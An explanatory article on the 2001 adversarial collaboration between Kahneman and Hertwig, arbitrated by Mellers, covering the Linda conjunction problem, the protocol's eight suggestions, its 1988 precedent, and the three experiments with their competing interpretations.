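# The first published protocol for adversarial collaboration: Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman's 2001 study of frequency formats

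## What Kahneman and Hertwig disagreed about

In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree jointly run tests that both sides accept beforehand, and publish the results together even if they still disagree. The first published protocol for this appeared in *Psychological Science* in July 2001. In *Do Frequency Representations Eliminate Conjunction Effects?*, the psychologists Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman made eight suggestions for such projects and reported the one they had just completed.

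Daniel Kahneman and Ralph Hertwig were the opponents. Kahneman, of Princeton University, had worked with Amos Tversky since around 1970 on the errors people make in intuitive judgment. Hertwig, of the Max Planck Institute for Human Development in Berlin, had worked with Gerd Gigerenzer, a persistent critic of that research. Barbara Mellers, of Ohio State University, was the arbiter. An arbiter is a colleague trusted by both rivals who coordinates the project, keeps the records, controls the data and settles procedural disputes.

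Kahneman and Hertwig had a narrow disagreement about how people judge probabilities. People often judge a description with two parts, such as "bank teller and feminist", to be more probable than one of the parts alone, even though it cannot be. Hertwig held that this error goes away when the question asks how many people out of 100 fit the description. Kahneman and Tversky had published an apparent counterexample in 1996. Hertwig attributed it to the ambiguity of the word "and", but Kahneman thought it was genuine.

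### The Linda problem

The best-known demonstration of the error, in Tversky and Kahneman's *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), uses a character sketch. Linda is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. In one version, 142 undergraduates at the University of British Columbia had to say whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second option.

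That answer breaks the conjunction rule, according to which "A and B" can never be more probable than A alone:

P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

Suppose that 5 of 100 women who fit the sketch are bank tellers. Any feminist bank tellers must be among those 5, so there cannbe more than 5 of them. If there are 3, a woman drawn at random from the 100 has a 5% chance of being a bank teller and a 3% chance of being a feminist bank teller. The rule holds whatever the numbers are, and whether or not feminism and bank work are related.

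Tversky and Kahneman explained the error by the representativeness heuristic, in which people judge how probable a category is by how closely the person described resembles its typical member. Linda sounds a little more like a feminist bank teller than a bank teller because "feminist" suits her. To check this explanation, they asked 88 students to rank eight statements about Linda by resemblance alone, and 85% put "feminist" above "feminist bank teller" and "feminist bank teller" above "bank teller". That order is reasonable for resemblance, which can increase as a description gets longer, but people who ranked the statements by probability produced almost the same order, with a correlation of .98 between the average ranks.

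Training in statistics did little to prevent conjunction errors in this ranking task. Among 32 doctoral students in decision science at Stanford's business school, 85% ranked the conjunction above "bank teller".

### Errors by people and effects in averages

The three 85% figures above come from within-subjects designs, in which the same people judge all the items. A researcher can compare one person's two answers to see whether they break the rule. In a between-subjects design, different groups judge different items, so this check isn't possible.

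If one student estimates that 30 of 100 women like Linda are feminist bank tellers, and a student in another group estimates that 10 are bank tellers, neither has contradicted themselves, because the first might have said, if asked, that 40 are bank tellers. But if researchers assign people to the groups at random, the groups should have similar beliefs on average. Average estimates of 30 in one group and 10 in the other would then mean that such people give inconsistent answers, even though nobody can say which of them made an error. This is a conjunction effect, which means a higher average estimate for "A and B" than for the less likely of A and B, whether or not the same people give both estimates.

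In *On the Reality of Cognitive Illusions*, Kahneman and Tversky (1996) compared the between-subjects design to a drug trial, which can show that one drug works better even though no patient takes both. They also thought this design was the cleaner test of a heuristic, because someone who sees "bank teller" next to "feminist bank teller" gets a hint about what the researcher is after, and a chance to notice that the first group contains the second and correct the answer.

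The drug analogy has a weakness that Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999) stressed in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*. People who see a question on its own think of a context that fits it, so two groups may judge their questions by different standards. The psychologist Michael Birnbaum made this point in the title of a 1999 paper, on how to show that 9 is greater than 221 by collecting the judgments from separate groups. Hertwig and Gigerenzer also quoted a 1990 warning by Mellers, the future arbiter, and two others that researchers should be "extremely cautious" with such comparisons. This problem probably affects a count out of 100 less than a rating on a scale without units, but it can affect both.

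### The argument over frequencies

Kahneman and Tversky were themselves the first to report that people make fewer errors when asked for counts instead of percentages. In their 1983 article, they described a health survey of men in British Columbia and asked what percentage had had a heart attack, and what percentage were both over 55 and had had one. Of 147 students, 65% gave a higher figure for the second group, which is an error because everyone in it also belongs to the first. Other students received the question in a frequency format, which asks how many of 100 people fit a description. Of these, 25% made the error, and the rate fell to 11% when students first estimated how many of the men were over 55. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that mentioning individual cases leads people to picture the groups and see that one lies inside the other.

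Gigerenzer drew a much larger conclusion in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear* (1991), arguing that several famous errors, including this one, shrink or vanish when researchers ask about frequencies instead of single events. For Linda, he relied on experiments Klaus Fiedler published in 1988, in which violations of the rule fell from 91% and 83% in two probability versions to 22% and 17% in two frequency versions. He also objected on philosophical grounds that frequentists, who define probability as relative frequency in the long run, do not accept that a single event such as Linda's being a bank teller has a probability, so on their view the students had broken no law of probability. Kahneman and Tversky found this far too permissive, because most people would agree that a given person is less likely to die within a week than within a year, and would call the opposite judgment a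 mistake. The objection does not apply to frequency formats anyway, because everyone accepts the rule for counts of women.

Hertwig and Gigerenzer later produced the strongest within-subjects result for the frequency format. They described 200 women with Linda's features and asked how many were bank tellers, how many were active feminists, and how many were both. None of the 20 students in Munich broke the conjunction rule, and 3 of 23 did in a second study in Salzburg. When the question used the word "probability", 82% to 88% of their participants had broken it.

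Their explanation was about language. When they asked 18 students to paraphrase "probability" in the Linda problem, only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical; most were words like "possibility" or "conceivability". Of 55 paraphrases of "frequency", all but one were mathematical. They also tried keeping the 200 women in the story while asking for the probability that one of them, picked at random and named Linda, was a bank teller or a feminist bank teller. Of 24 people, 16 (67%) still broke the rule. The groups were small, but chance is unlikely to explain a gap between 67% and 13%, and the result counts against the idea that describing a countable group of people is enough to prevent the error.

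By the time that paper appeared, Kahneman and Tversky had moved the argument to other ground. If people obey the rule because a frequency question helps them notice that one group contains the other, then the help should be gone when nobody sees both groups. If the error belongs only to judgments about single events, as they understood Gigerenzer to claim, estimates of frequency should obey the rule in either design. So in 1996 they asked Stanford students to suppose that 1,000 women fit Linda's description:

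- 36 students estimated the numbers of high school teachers, bank tellers, and "bank tellers and active feminists".
- 33 students estimated only high school teachers and bank tellers.
- 31 students estimated only high school teachers and "bank tellers and active feminists".

The target items, whose estimates were under study, were "bank tellers" and "feminist bank tellers." "Teachers" was a filler item, an extra description judged alongside the target.

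Of the students who saw everything, 64% obeyed the rule, well short of the clean result Hertwig and Gigerenzer would later report. The effect reappeared between the other two groups. The median answer was in the category "13–20" for bank tellers and "more than 50" for feminist bank tellers, a statistically significant difference. Kahneman and Tversky concluded that the effect depends on whether people have a chance to notice that one set contains the other, and that switching from probabilities to frequencies does not by itself remove the heuristic.

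The exchange was bad-tempered. Kahneman and Tversky accused Gigerenzer of misrepresenting their work and called the result "a caricature of refutation". In *On Narrow Norms and Vague Heuristics*, Gigerenzer (1996) replied that they had got his claim wrong, and that he had never simply said that frequency formats remove every illusion. His 1991 chapter gives some support to both sides, because he promised in the headings to make illusions disappear but wrote in the text that the conjunction fallacy "largely disappears". In a postscript, Kahneman and Tversky insisted that the between-subjects result needed explaining whether or not anyone called it an error. Tversky died in June 1996.

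### Two meanings of "and"

Hertwig responded to the challenge in an unpublished 1997 manuscript. His explanation, the semantic-ambiguity hypothesis, is that some people read "bank tellers and feminists" as everyone in either group (the union), rather than only those in both (the intersection). Ordinary English allows this reading. A host who invites "friends and colleagues" to a party is not inviting only colleagues who are also friends.

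The intersection and the union can differ greatly in size. If 60 of 100 women are feminists, 5 are bank tellers and 3 are both, the intersection is 3 and the union is 62. A student who answers 62 has made no error, because a union is never smaller than either of its parts. A minority of such students would be enough to pull the group's average far above the average for bank tellers.

Hertwig also noticed that the wording had changed between 1983 and 1996. The original statement was that Linda "is a bank teller and is active in the feminist movement", which has two verbs and one subject. The frequency question joined two plural nouns, "bank tellers and active feminists", and he thought the ambiguity was especially strong there. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss later acknowledged in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and* (2008) that the original wording did not have this ambiguity.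 The hypothesis therefore addressed the 1996 experiment and does not explain the original Linda result, which Hertwig and Gigerenzer attributed to the word "probability".

To test it, Hertwig repeated the between-subjects comparison at the University of Munich with three groups of 30 students and a new phrase, "bank tellers who are active in the feminist movement". Everyone also estimated the number of high school teachers, as at Stanford. Mellers and colleagues give the results, out of 1,000 women:

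| Target item | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank tellers | 132 | 95 | 149 |
| Bank tellers **and** active feminists | 337 | 250 | 293 |
| Bank tellers **who are** active in the feminist movement | 125 | 23 | 171 |

Hertwig got the same effect as Kahneman and Tversky when the phrase used "and", but the effect disappeared when it used "who are". Of the students who judged the "and" phrase, 30% asked, unprompted, whether it meant the union or the intersection. The experimenter told them to use whichever reading seemed most appropriate.

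The questions are good evidence that people noticed the ambiguity, but we can't tell from them how many settled on the union. Estimates also varied so much that the difference of 7 between the means for "bank tellers" and "who are" has a standard error of about 41, so a study with 30 people per group could have missed a modest conjunction effect. The medians favour Hertwig more clearly, since the median estimate with "who are" was about a quarter of the median for "bank tellers".

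A bigger difficulty was that the new phrase changed two things. It ruled out the union reading, and it also made it much easier to see that the women are a subset of the bank tellers, so Kahneman could accept every number in the table and keep his theory.

### What each man predicted

When the joint project began, Kahneman conceded that "and" can be ambiguous, but he did not believe that the Stanford students had read it as a union. He thought they had pictured a typical feminist bank teller and judged how well Linda matched her. He also thought that "who are" is restrictive, so a reader starts from the bank tellers, picks out some of them, and thinks of an intersection. He therefore agreed with Hertwig, though for a different reason, that "who are" would produce no conjunction effect, and testing that wording could not decide between them.

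Hertwig then proposed "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement". The second "are" makes the union reading unlikely, and the phrase adapts the two-verb wording of 1983 to a frequency question. Kahneman accepted it and predicted that the effect would still appear. He also proposed "feminist bank tellers", which has no "and" to misread, and predicted an effect there too. Mellers and colleagues record no separate prediction from Hertwig for that phrase, though his hypothesis about "and" gives no reason to expect an effect without that word.

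| Phrase | Who introduced it | Hertwig expected | Kahneman expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| "and" | Kahneman and Tversky, 1996 | An effect, from union readings | An effect, from representativeness |
| "who are" | Hertwig, 1997 | No effect | No effect |
| "and are" | Hertwig, for the joint project | No effect | An effect |
| "feminist bank tellers" | Kahneman, for the joint project | No prediction on record | An effect |

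The "and are" wording was therefore the main test. If people gave higher estimates for that phrase than for "bank tellers", a misread "and" could hardly be the cause. If they did not, Kahneman would have to explain why representativeness had not produced the effect with a wording he had accepted in advance.

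## The eight rules and where they came from

When psychologists disagree in print, usually one publishes a critique, the person criticized replies, and the critic may add a rejoinder. Kahneman had come to hate these exchanges. In *Experiences of Collaborative Research* (2003), he described them as "absurdly competitive" and wrote that hardly anyone in them admits an error or learns from the other side. He called this "angry science" and found it demeaning because he lost his objectivity once he started scoring points.

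In his 2022 lecture *Adversarial Collaboration*, Kahneman said that critics usually caricature the target's position, refute the weakest argument in the caricature and announce that nothing is left. He made it a policy not to answer hostile papers, which Tversky thought irresponsible, but he didn't always keep to it. When two friends wrote an aggressive comment on one of his papers, he proposed joint research. They refused, and one said that a controversy would be more interesting. Kahneman wrote a snide reply, but the day before it was due, he suggested a joint piece that would start with the points of agreement and then give both views topic by topic, and they accepted.

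The psychologist Lee Jussim doesn't share Kahneman's dislike of published criticism. In *Adversarial Collaborations*, an online exchange with Clark and Ferguson, he replied that the best way to correct the record is to try to correct it, and that some errors can be corrected without new data. His example was a review article that, by his account, counted Stalin and Castro as conservatives because they tried to hold on to power. No experiment could settle whether that is a sensible use of the word. Joint experiments help when people disagree about what a study would find, as Kahneman and Hertwig did.

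### A dispute about regret

Kahneman drew up his first protocol for a disagreement with friends. He had argued that people regret what they did more than what they failed to do. Suppose two investors own shares in company A, and each would be $100,000 richer if they had held shares in company B instead. One never owned B, while the other owned it and sold. The one who sold will probably feel worse. But Thomas Gilovich and Victoria Medvec had found that in the long run people regret their inactions more, and thought the pain of a regretted action fades faster. Kahneman replied that long-term regrets about inaction are mostly wistful and not very painful.

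*Varieties of regret* (Gilovich, Medvec and Kahneman, 1998) reported three joint studies of the emotions that accompany regret. Regretted actions mainly brought "hot" emotions such as anger. Regretted inactions brought wistful feelings such as nostalgia, as Kahneman had argued, but also despair, which fitted Gilovich and Medvec's view. Kahneman later said that everyone had been wrong, though in print the three credited each side with being partly right.

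The collaboration with Hertwig was harder. Kahneman recalled that both men "really wanted to win" and did not entirely trust each other, so they needed an arbiter.

### The eight suggestions

Mellers and colleagues revised Kahneman's protocol in light of their own experience. They offered the revised rules as suggestions that "would have made our experience better", and mentioned "mishaps" without listing them. The rules are therefore partly what they wished they had done, and we can't assume they followed every one.

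**1. Propose joint research before attacking.** Anyone tempted to write a critique, or to run an experiment to refute a recent paper, should first consider a joint project under agreed rules. If their theories or laboratory practices differ greatly, the rivals should consider asking a trusted colleague to arbitrate. Ideally, the collaboration begins before either side has a public position to defend. It was partly too late for Kahneman and Hertwig, because Kahneman and Tversky had published their 1996 experiment and Hertwig had already written his answer.

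**2. Record predictions and what they would mean.** The rivals agree on the details of a first study. They try to identify results that would change their minds at least somewhat, and explain beforehand how they would interpret results that contradicted their expectations. The arbiter keeps the record.

Researchers can commit to a prediction without committing to what its failure would mean. Hertwig predicted that "bank tellers and are active in the feminist movement" would produce no conjunction effect. He could also have agreed that, if the effect appeared anyway, people reading "and" as a union did not cause the 1996 result. Without that commitment, someone whose prediction fails can decide that the test was never fair. Kahneman had seen this in experiments with his wife, the psychologist Anne Treisman, when each explained away results they had agreed would count against them.

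Written records also help because people may honestly remember their commitments differently. Kahneman said that he and Hertwig argued about exactly what they had predicted, which taught him how much note-taking such a project needs. Their article reports predictions for the main wordings, but it does not report either man saying in advance what an unwelcome result would mean. Stating this in advance may be one of the things they wished they had done.

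**3. Repeat disputed unpublished work.** If the rivals disagree about unpublished data, the first study should include a replication that both accept. Otherwise they may spend the project arguing about results that only one of them could check. Hertwig's Munich experiment was unpublished, and the first joint experiment included its "who are" wording. That wording could not separate the two theories, but it could show whether the Munich result held elsewhere. The replication was not exact, since the Munich students estimated numbers out of 1,000 women and the American students out of 100.

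**4. Expect the first study to be inconclusive.** The rivals accept this in advance, and each side may propose one additional experiment. Mellers and colleagues wanted to use "the fount of hindsight wisdom" that becomes available when people get results they dislike. The rivals plan these experiments together, and the arbiter settles disagreements.

Kahneman called this the key statement in the protocol. It gives the side that does badly in the first round a reason to stay, and the limit of one experiment each stops the project from going on forever. Hertwig used his turn to ask for a study without filler items, and Kahneman used his to ask for one with several. They wrote that they could easily have imagined more studies but had agreed to stop there.

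The order of the turns gave Kahneman an advantage, because he chose his experiment after seeing the result of Hertwig's, and Hertwig had no turn left. The suggestions don't cover this, but rivals could avoid the problem by submitting both proposals after the first study, before anyone runs either one.

**5. Publish together, with separate discussions if necessary.** The rivals agree in advance to write one article with everyone as an author. The arbiter can write the introduction, the results and any agreed conclusions. If serious disagreements remain, each rival writes a separate discussion. The rivals agree on the length beforehand, and the arbiter enforces it. An author with more to say can use a footnote to tell readers where to find it.

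The early commitment matters because a rival who does badly has an obvious reason to drop out later. The separate discussions guard against the risk that the only text both rivals would sign is too vague to be useful. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Inside the Psychologist's Studio*, Kahneman thought it "nonsensical" to expect all of a paper's authors to agree, and believed this expectation weakens papers. The length limit keeps the discussions from becoming another round of reply and rejoinder. In 2001 Hertwig and Kahneman took roughly a page each, and neither used the footnote.

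**6. Let the arbiter control the data.** If one rival refuses to cooperate, the arbiter may publish with the other, and the report must explain what happened. Co-authors can normally block a paper by refusing to sign it, so a rival could bury an unwelcome result. Under this rule, a rival who walks out can't stop publication and loses the chance to explain the results in their own words. Mellers collected the data for the joint experiments and both rivals signed the article, so she never had to publish without one of them. She and her co-authors don't say whether she had that right from the start or they thought of it afterwards.

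This gives the arbiter a great deal of power, and the suggestions include no way to appeal. Mellers was already familiar with the argument, having co-written the 1990 warning about comparing judgments from separate groups, which Hertwig quoted in his discussion to support his own case. The rivals need an arbiter they both trust, even though that person may well have opinions. An arbiter can also take precautions. One arbiter in a survey by Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, blinded herself to the experimental conditions before analysing the data.

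**7. Work quickly.** The rivals should finish all the experiments and writing by deadlines they agreed in advance, because delay is likely to cause discord. This rule seems to come from experience. Hertwig's manuscript dates from 1997, the journal received the joint article on 26 July 2000, and Kahneman remembered the project as long and sometimes "quite unpleasant".

**8. The arbiter has the casting vote on where to publish.** The authors should also warn editors that requests for major revisions are likely to cause impossible problems. Rivals may have negotiated a paragraph line by line, and a reviewer who wants it rewritten can restart the argument. *Psychological Science* accepted the 2001 article 30 days after receiving it, so the authors probably had little to renegotiate.

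The last suggestion has a drawback, since reviewers sometimes find real faults. In *Teams of Rivals* (American Scientist, 2025), Clark, Jussim and two colleagues recommend combining adversarial collaboration with registered reports, in which a journal reviews the plan and provisionally accepts the paper before anyone collects data. Reviewers can then request improvements to the experiment before the rivals run it.

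### The 1988 precedent

The 2001 article presented adversarial collaboration as "a new method for resolving scientific debate". Edwin Locke, who had mediated a similar project in the 1980s, told the authors that the method already existed. In November, four months after publication, Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman (2001) acknowledged in an *Erratum* that the method, "though good, is not new". They apologised to Locke and to the two opponents in the earlier project, Gary Latham and Miriam Erez.

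Latham, Erez and Locke published their study in the *Journal of Applied Psychology* in 1988. Latham and Erez disagreed about whether people become more committed to a goal, and perform better, if they help to set it. Erez's experiments suggested that they do, while Latham's suggested that it makes little difference. Christopher Castille, in an account for the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology (SIOP), describes how the two reviewed each other's studies and then, with Locke present, listed possible reasons for the conflicting results. Latham thought that Erez's tasks might have seemed less important to participants. Erez's participants had held discussions in groups of five or six, while Latham's had dealt with a single supervisor or experimenter. Erez had also worked in Israel, which they considered a more collectivist society than the United States or Canada.

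Erez and Latham also gave different instructions, which neither had described fully in print. When Erez assigned a goal, she told people what score to reach and how long they had. Latham thanked his participants, explained who had commissioned the work and told them that the goal was "difficult but attainable". The three researchers called these approaches "tell" and "tell and sell".

Latham and Erez designed four experiments, two each, and research assistants ran them at the University of Washington and the University of Maryland. They had originally planned two, with two more if needed. The instructions were the main reason for the conflicting results. With "tell and sell" instructions, assigned goals worked as well as goals people had helped set, so Erez's participation groups had looked good partly because her comparison groups had received curt instructions.

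Four other factors contributed: the difficulty of the goal, whether people had set their own goal before the experimenter introduced another, instructions meant to build confidence, and instructions to reject goals they disliked. Castille reports that these affected commitment but not performance. The article also disclosed mistakes during the experiments and ended with a separate commentary from each author, because some disagreements remained.

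The mediator, the joint design, the optional extra experiments and the separate commentaries had therefore all appeared in print 13 years before the 2001 article. But Latham and Erez each directed their own studies, whereas Mellers collected the data for both rivals. The rule that lets an arbiter publish without one of the rivals gives the arbiter even more control, and makes most sense when the rivals don't trust each other.

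Tetlock, a longtime advocate of adversarial collaboration, told Berger (2022), in *In the pursuit of scientific truth, working with adversaries can pay off*, that Kahneman came up with the phrase but would be quick to say he had not invented the concept.

### Can a losing side rescue its theory?

The extra experiment could help a rival save a failed theory. A rival whose prediction fails can look for special circumstances in which it would have succeeded, test those, and finish even with the other side. The rule also weakens the earlier promise to name results that would change one's mind, because that promise is easy to make when everyone has agreed that the first study won't settle anything.

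But people rescue their theories anyway, usually by publishing a reply with an excuse that nobody tests. Under the protocol, they have to test the excuse in an experiment, which the rival helps to plan and which can fail. If it succeeds, the theory survives with a new condition, so it covers less than its author first thought. In his lecture, Kahneman borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Imre Lakatos between theories that become more refined when challenged and theories that people merely defend. He thought the difference "eventually becomes obvious to everyone—except perhaps the theorist".

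This answer is convincing for one round, but then the project ends and any new explanation goes untested. Kahneman admitted that he came up with his own explanation of the final results after seeing them. The suggestions also don't require anyone to repeat a surprising result before building an explanation on it.

### Is the method least feasible where it is most needed?

Two supporters of the method, Tetlock and Mitchell, raised a more serious objection. In *Unconscious Prejudice and Accountability Systems* (2009), they argued that adversarial collaboration is least feasible where it is most needed. They were writing about whether unconscious prejudice leads managers to discriminate, and what the law should do about it.

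They thought that both camps could explain away almost any result. If a test of unconscious prejudice failed to predict discrimination, its supporters could switch to a "better" test or call the measure of discrimination too crude. If laboratory experiments found bias, critics could object that real workplaces have checks that laboratories lack. The camps also disagreed about how much proof is enough, because that depends on whether it is worse to blame an innocent employer or to clear a guilty one. Kahneman and Hertwig had a much easier task. Both accepted the conjunction rule for counts of people, and no court case depended on their dispute over how students read "and".

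Personal hostility makes things worse. Ferguson, a psychologist who has taken part in a couple of adversarial collaborations, said in the exchange with Jussim and Clark that scholars in many of these areas "have often worked hard to destroy each other". He thought it a fantasy that they would choose to spend years working together.

Tetlock and Mitchell still recommended the method. They wanted each camp to state in advance how large or small an effect would have to be to change its view of the psychology and its position on policy. If a camp won't name a figure, outsiders can reasonably doubt that evidence would change its mind. Clark, Jussim and their colleagues point out that if people refuse to take part, others with less at stake may take their place. The study can then go ahead, though the people who refused can still disown the results.

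The best reply is that adversarial collaboration has since proved feasible even in a field that Tetlock and Mitchell had used to show how hard it would be. Tetlock's CV of October 2025 lists one, in press at the *Journal of Personality and Social Psychology*, on how indirect measures of racial attitudes relate to discriminatory outcomes. Tetlock and Mitchell are among its 13 authors.

The disagreement about how much proof to require is harder to resolve. Tetlock told Berger that he still had doubts about disputes with high policy stakes, where one side may fear wrongly accepting a claim and the other may fear wrongly rejecting it. A joint study can estimate how well a test predicts discrimination, but both sides could accept the estimate and still disagree about whether it justifies changing the law.

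## The three experiments and what they showed

Kahneman, Hertwig and Mellers designed three between-subjects experiments together. Each student read the sketch of Linda and estimated how many of 100 people like her fit one target item. They did the same for James, who grew up in a bohemian family, dropped out of college and travelled to Asia to learn crafts. His likely target was "artists" and his unlikely target was "Republicans".

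Mellers and colleagues report these average estimates for Linda, with standard errors in parentheses:

| Target item | Experiment 1: one filler | Experiment 2: no fillers | Experiment 3: five fillers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feminists | 58.1 (2.4) | 47.7 (3.4) | 47.9 (4.5) |
| Bank tellers | 24.6 (1.9) | 21.4 (2.0) | 14.3 (2.9) |
| "and" | 39.9 (2.0) | 30.4 (2.3) | 26.4 (3.9) |
| "and are" | 40.2 (2.7) | 21.8 (2.1) | 22.8 (2.7) |

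A standard error measures how far an average is likely to be off by chance. A difference of more than about twice its standard error usually counts as statistically significant.

### Experiment 1: one filler item

Undergraduates at Ohio State University answered the first set of questions at home for course credit, as part of a longer questionnaire. Each group had about 108 students. Besides the target, each student judged one filler item per story, "high school teachers" for Linda and "unemployed" for James.

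The main test was whether "and are" would get higher estimates than "bank tellers". The difference was 15.6 (40.2 − 24.6), with a standard error of about 3.3 (√(2.7² + 1.9²)). The difference is almost five times its standard error, so chance is a very poor explanation. Kahneman had predicted this effect and Hertwig had predicted none. The estimates for "and" and "and are" were also nearly identical, although only "and" was supposed to be ambiguous. "Feminist bank tellers" averaged 32.3, also significantly higher than "bank tellers", as Kahneman had predicted.

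Hertwig and Kahneman had both expected no effect for "bank tellers who are feminists", but estimates for that phrase averaged 34.6. Apparently many students did not read "who are" as restrictively as Kahneman had assumed. Only "feminists who are bank tellers", which averaged 27.6, showed no significant effect.

The James description produced no conjunction effect with any phrase. The average estimate was 28.9 for "Republicans", 33.1 for "Republicans and artists" and 32.0 with "and are". The three researchers afterwards thought that James left less room for an effect, because the estimates for artists and Republicans were only 12.1 apart, compared with 33.5 for feminists and bank tellers. They also suspected that the filler fit James so well that it might have pushed the two target estimates closer together. Students thought that 55.3 of 100 people like him would be unemployed, compared with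 41.0 for artists. Hertwig therefore removed the fillers in his extra experiment.

### Experiment 2: no filler items

Ohio State undergraduates, about 96 per group, each received $1 for judging one target item in each of three stories. The third story was adapted from Tversky and Kahneman's 1983 article.

This time the results matched Hertwig's original predictions. "And" still produced an effect for Linda, with an average 9.0 higher than for "bank tellers". Neither "and are" nor "who are" produced a significant effect. The average for "and are" was only 0.4 higher than for "bank tellers", with a standard error of 2.9. The third story showed the same pattern.

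For James the contrast was even larger. "Republicans" averaged 19.8 and "and are" averaged 20.0, but "Republicans and artists" averaged 42.7, nearly as high as "artists" alone at 45.1. We would expect an average that high if many students had counted everyone in either group.

Kahneman wrote that it was "a complete surprise" that the effect disappeared with "and are". He suspected that people analyse an item more carefully when they see it alone, while a filler encourages them to compare overall impressions. He brought the fillers back in his own extra experiment.

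### Experiment 3: five filler items and a ranking

Kahneman's experiment used volunteers in a class at the University of California, Berkeley, about 40 per group. For each story, they judged one target category and five fillers. The fillers for the Linda story included psychiatric social workers, insurance people and members of the League of Women Voters. The students ranked the six categories from most to least frequent, then estimated a number for each.

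The conjunction effect returned with the wording "and are". For Linda, the "and are" item averaged 8.5 higher than "bank tellers", with a standard error of about 4.0. For James, the "and are" item averaged 21.4 and "Republicans" averaged 12.7. Both differences were significant.

Mellers and colleagues report that "and" and "and are" did not differ here, but the groups were too small to show that the wording made no difference. For Linda, the average for "and" was 3.6 higher, with a standard error of 4.7, so the true difference could easily have been as large as the 8.6 found in Experiment 2. Experiment 1 is much better evidence against the semantic-ambiguity hypothesis, because its groups were larger and the two averages were almost equal.

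### Did the fillers cause the difference?

The researchers never varied the filler items alone, so the experiments don't establish that fillers determine whether the effect appears, though the results for Linda fit that idea fairly well. The experiments also differed in other ways. Experiment 1 was part of a long take-home questionnaire done for credit, and Experiment 2 was a paid task with an extra story. Experiment 3 took place in a classroom at another university and added the ranking task.

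Asking people to rank groups may itself make them more likely to break the conjunction rule. Hertwig and colleagues describe a 1995 experiment in which 21 of 25 people broke the rule when they ranked groups by frequency, compared with 3 of 23 who estimated numbers in another version. Hertwig thought an ambiguous "and" explained part of the gap. The people who ranked groups also ranked "bank tellers" directly against the conjunction, which nobody in Experiment 3 did, so the result may not apply to that experiment.

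Chance could also explain part of the pattern. The "and are" effect for Linda was 15.2 larger in Experiment 1 than in Experiment 2, with a standard error of about 4.4, so that difference is unlikely to be due to chance. But the effect was only 8.1 larger in Experiment 3 than in Experiment 2, with a standard error of about 4.9. A better test would have randomly assigned students at one university to the same questionnaire with or without fillers.

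### How Hertwig and Kahneman explained the results

Hertwig and Kahneman agreed that a filler makes people compare it with the target. They based this on Experiment 1, where about two thirds of the students gave estimates for the target and the filler that added up to 100, although nobody had asked them to. Those totals make little sense as counts of people, since many women like Linda would be neither bank tellers nor high school teachers. The students seem to have divided 100 points between the two options according to how well each suited her. One student might give teachers 75 and bank tellers 25, while a student in another group gives teachers 60 and feminist bank tellers 40. This produces a conjunction effect even if neither student has thought about how many such women there are.

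Conjunction effects were more common among students whose estimates added up to 100, both in Ohio and in Hertwig's earlier Munich data. Only a third of the Munich students had answered that way, and Hertwig offered this as the reason "who are" produced an effect in Ohio but not in Munich. The evidence has two weaknesses. Students chose whether to make their answers add up, so those who did may have differed in other ways, such as how carefully they read the question. And in Experiment 1, "and are" produced an effect even among students whose answers did not add up to 100.

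Hertwig and Kahneman disagreed about how the comparison affects the estimates. Hertwig thought fillers distort them. Between Experiments 2 and 3, the average for "bank tellers" fell from 21.4 to 14.3, while the averages for "and are" and "feminists" hardly changed. The same pattern appeared for James, where the average for "Republicans" fell from 19.8 to 12.7. Hertwig concluded that researchers could make conjunction effects appear or disappear by choosing particular fillers.

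Hertwig's explanation works less well for Experiment 1. The average for "bank tellers" was slightly higher there than in Experiment 2, and the effect came from "and are", which was almost twice as high. Hertwig would have to say that different fillers distort estimates in different ways. That is possible, and he called for research on it, but it makes his explanation harder to test. He accepted that ambiguity had played less of a role in Experiments 1 and 3 but still thought it explained Experiment 2 well.

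Kahneman's explanation rested on two ways of thinking about a category. People can picture its typical member, which is quick, or think of it as a set of individuals, which takes more effort. He thought fillers encouraged the quick way, and that a student with only one item to judge would pay more attention to the words and notice that "and are" restricts the group to people who are both.

Kahneman then had to explain why plain "and" still produced an effect in Experiment 2. He saw no reason to think that people had read it as a union there, because they had not done so in the other experiments. But if fillers change how people approach the question, as he believed, the other experiments may not show how people read "and" in Experiment 2. His explanation also requires careful readers to see the restriction in "and are" but miss it in "and", which makes them quite close to the reader Hertwig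 had in mind.

Kahneman proposed ways to test his explanation. If people repeated Experiment 2 while doing a mildly demanding task, or while in a good mood, the effect with "and are" should return. If they repeated Experiment 1 but had to read the items aloud, the effect should shrink. He also suggested having people mark a Venn diagram to show what they took "and" to mean.

### Asking people what "and" means

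In the 2008 article with Benz and Krauss, Hertwig took up the last suggestion. They gave 119 people in Berlin the Linda question with no fillers. Participants then shaded the part of two overlapping circles that matched the number they had just estimated. Of the 59 people who judged "bank tellers and active feminists", 14 shaded the union and 45 the intersection.

The 14 union readers gave an average estimate of 59.1, and the 45 intersection readers gave 10.2. The combined average is (14 × 59.1 + 45 × 10.2) / 59 ≈ 21.8, about three times the average of 7.1 that another group gave for "bank tellers." Most of this conjunction effect came from the union readers, a quarter of the 59 participants, and without them the difference was no longer significant.

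But the diagram came after the estimate, so someone who had answered 60 because Linda sounds like a feminist might well have shaded a large area to match. Hertwig and colleagues replied that participants had judged only one item and so had no inconsistency to cover up. That addresses people who want to hide a mistake, but not those who simply match the drawing to the number. The result for "feminist bank tellers" avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on sorting people by their own answers. A separate group of 30 gave that phrase an average of 8.4, close to the 7.1 for "bank tellers". Kahneman could still say that they had answered carefully because they saw only one item.

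Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004), in *The conjunction fallacy*, reported two experiments with questions meant to prevent misreading. In one problem, which Hertwig and colleagues describe, people imagined 100 randomly chosen Scandinavians and picked the largest of three groups: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair and without blue eyes. Blond hair and blue eyes are two features of one person, so a union reading is unlikely. The last option was meant to stop people from taking "blond hair" to mean "blond hair but not blue eyes". Still, 46% chose blond hair and blue eyes, and 61% in total broke the conjunction rule by choosing one of the last two groups.

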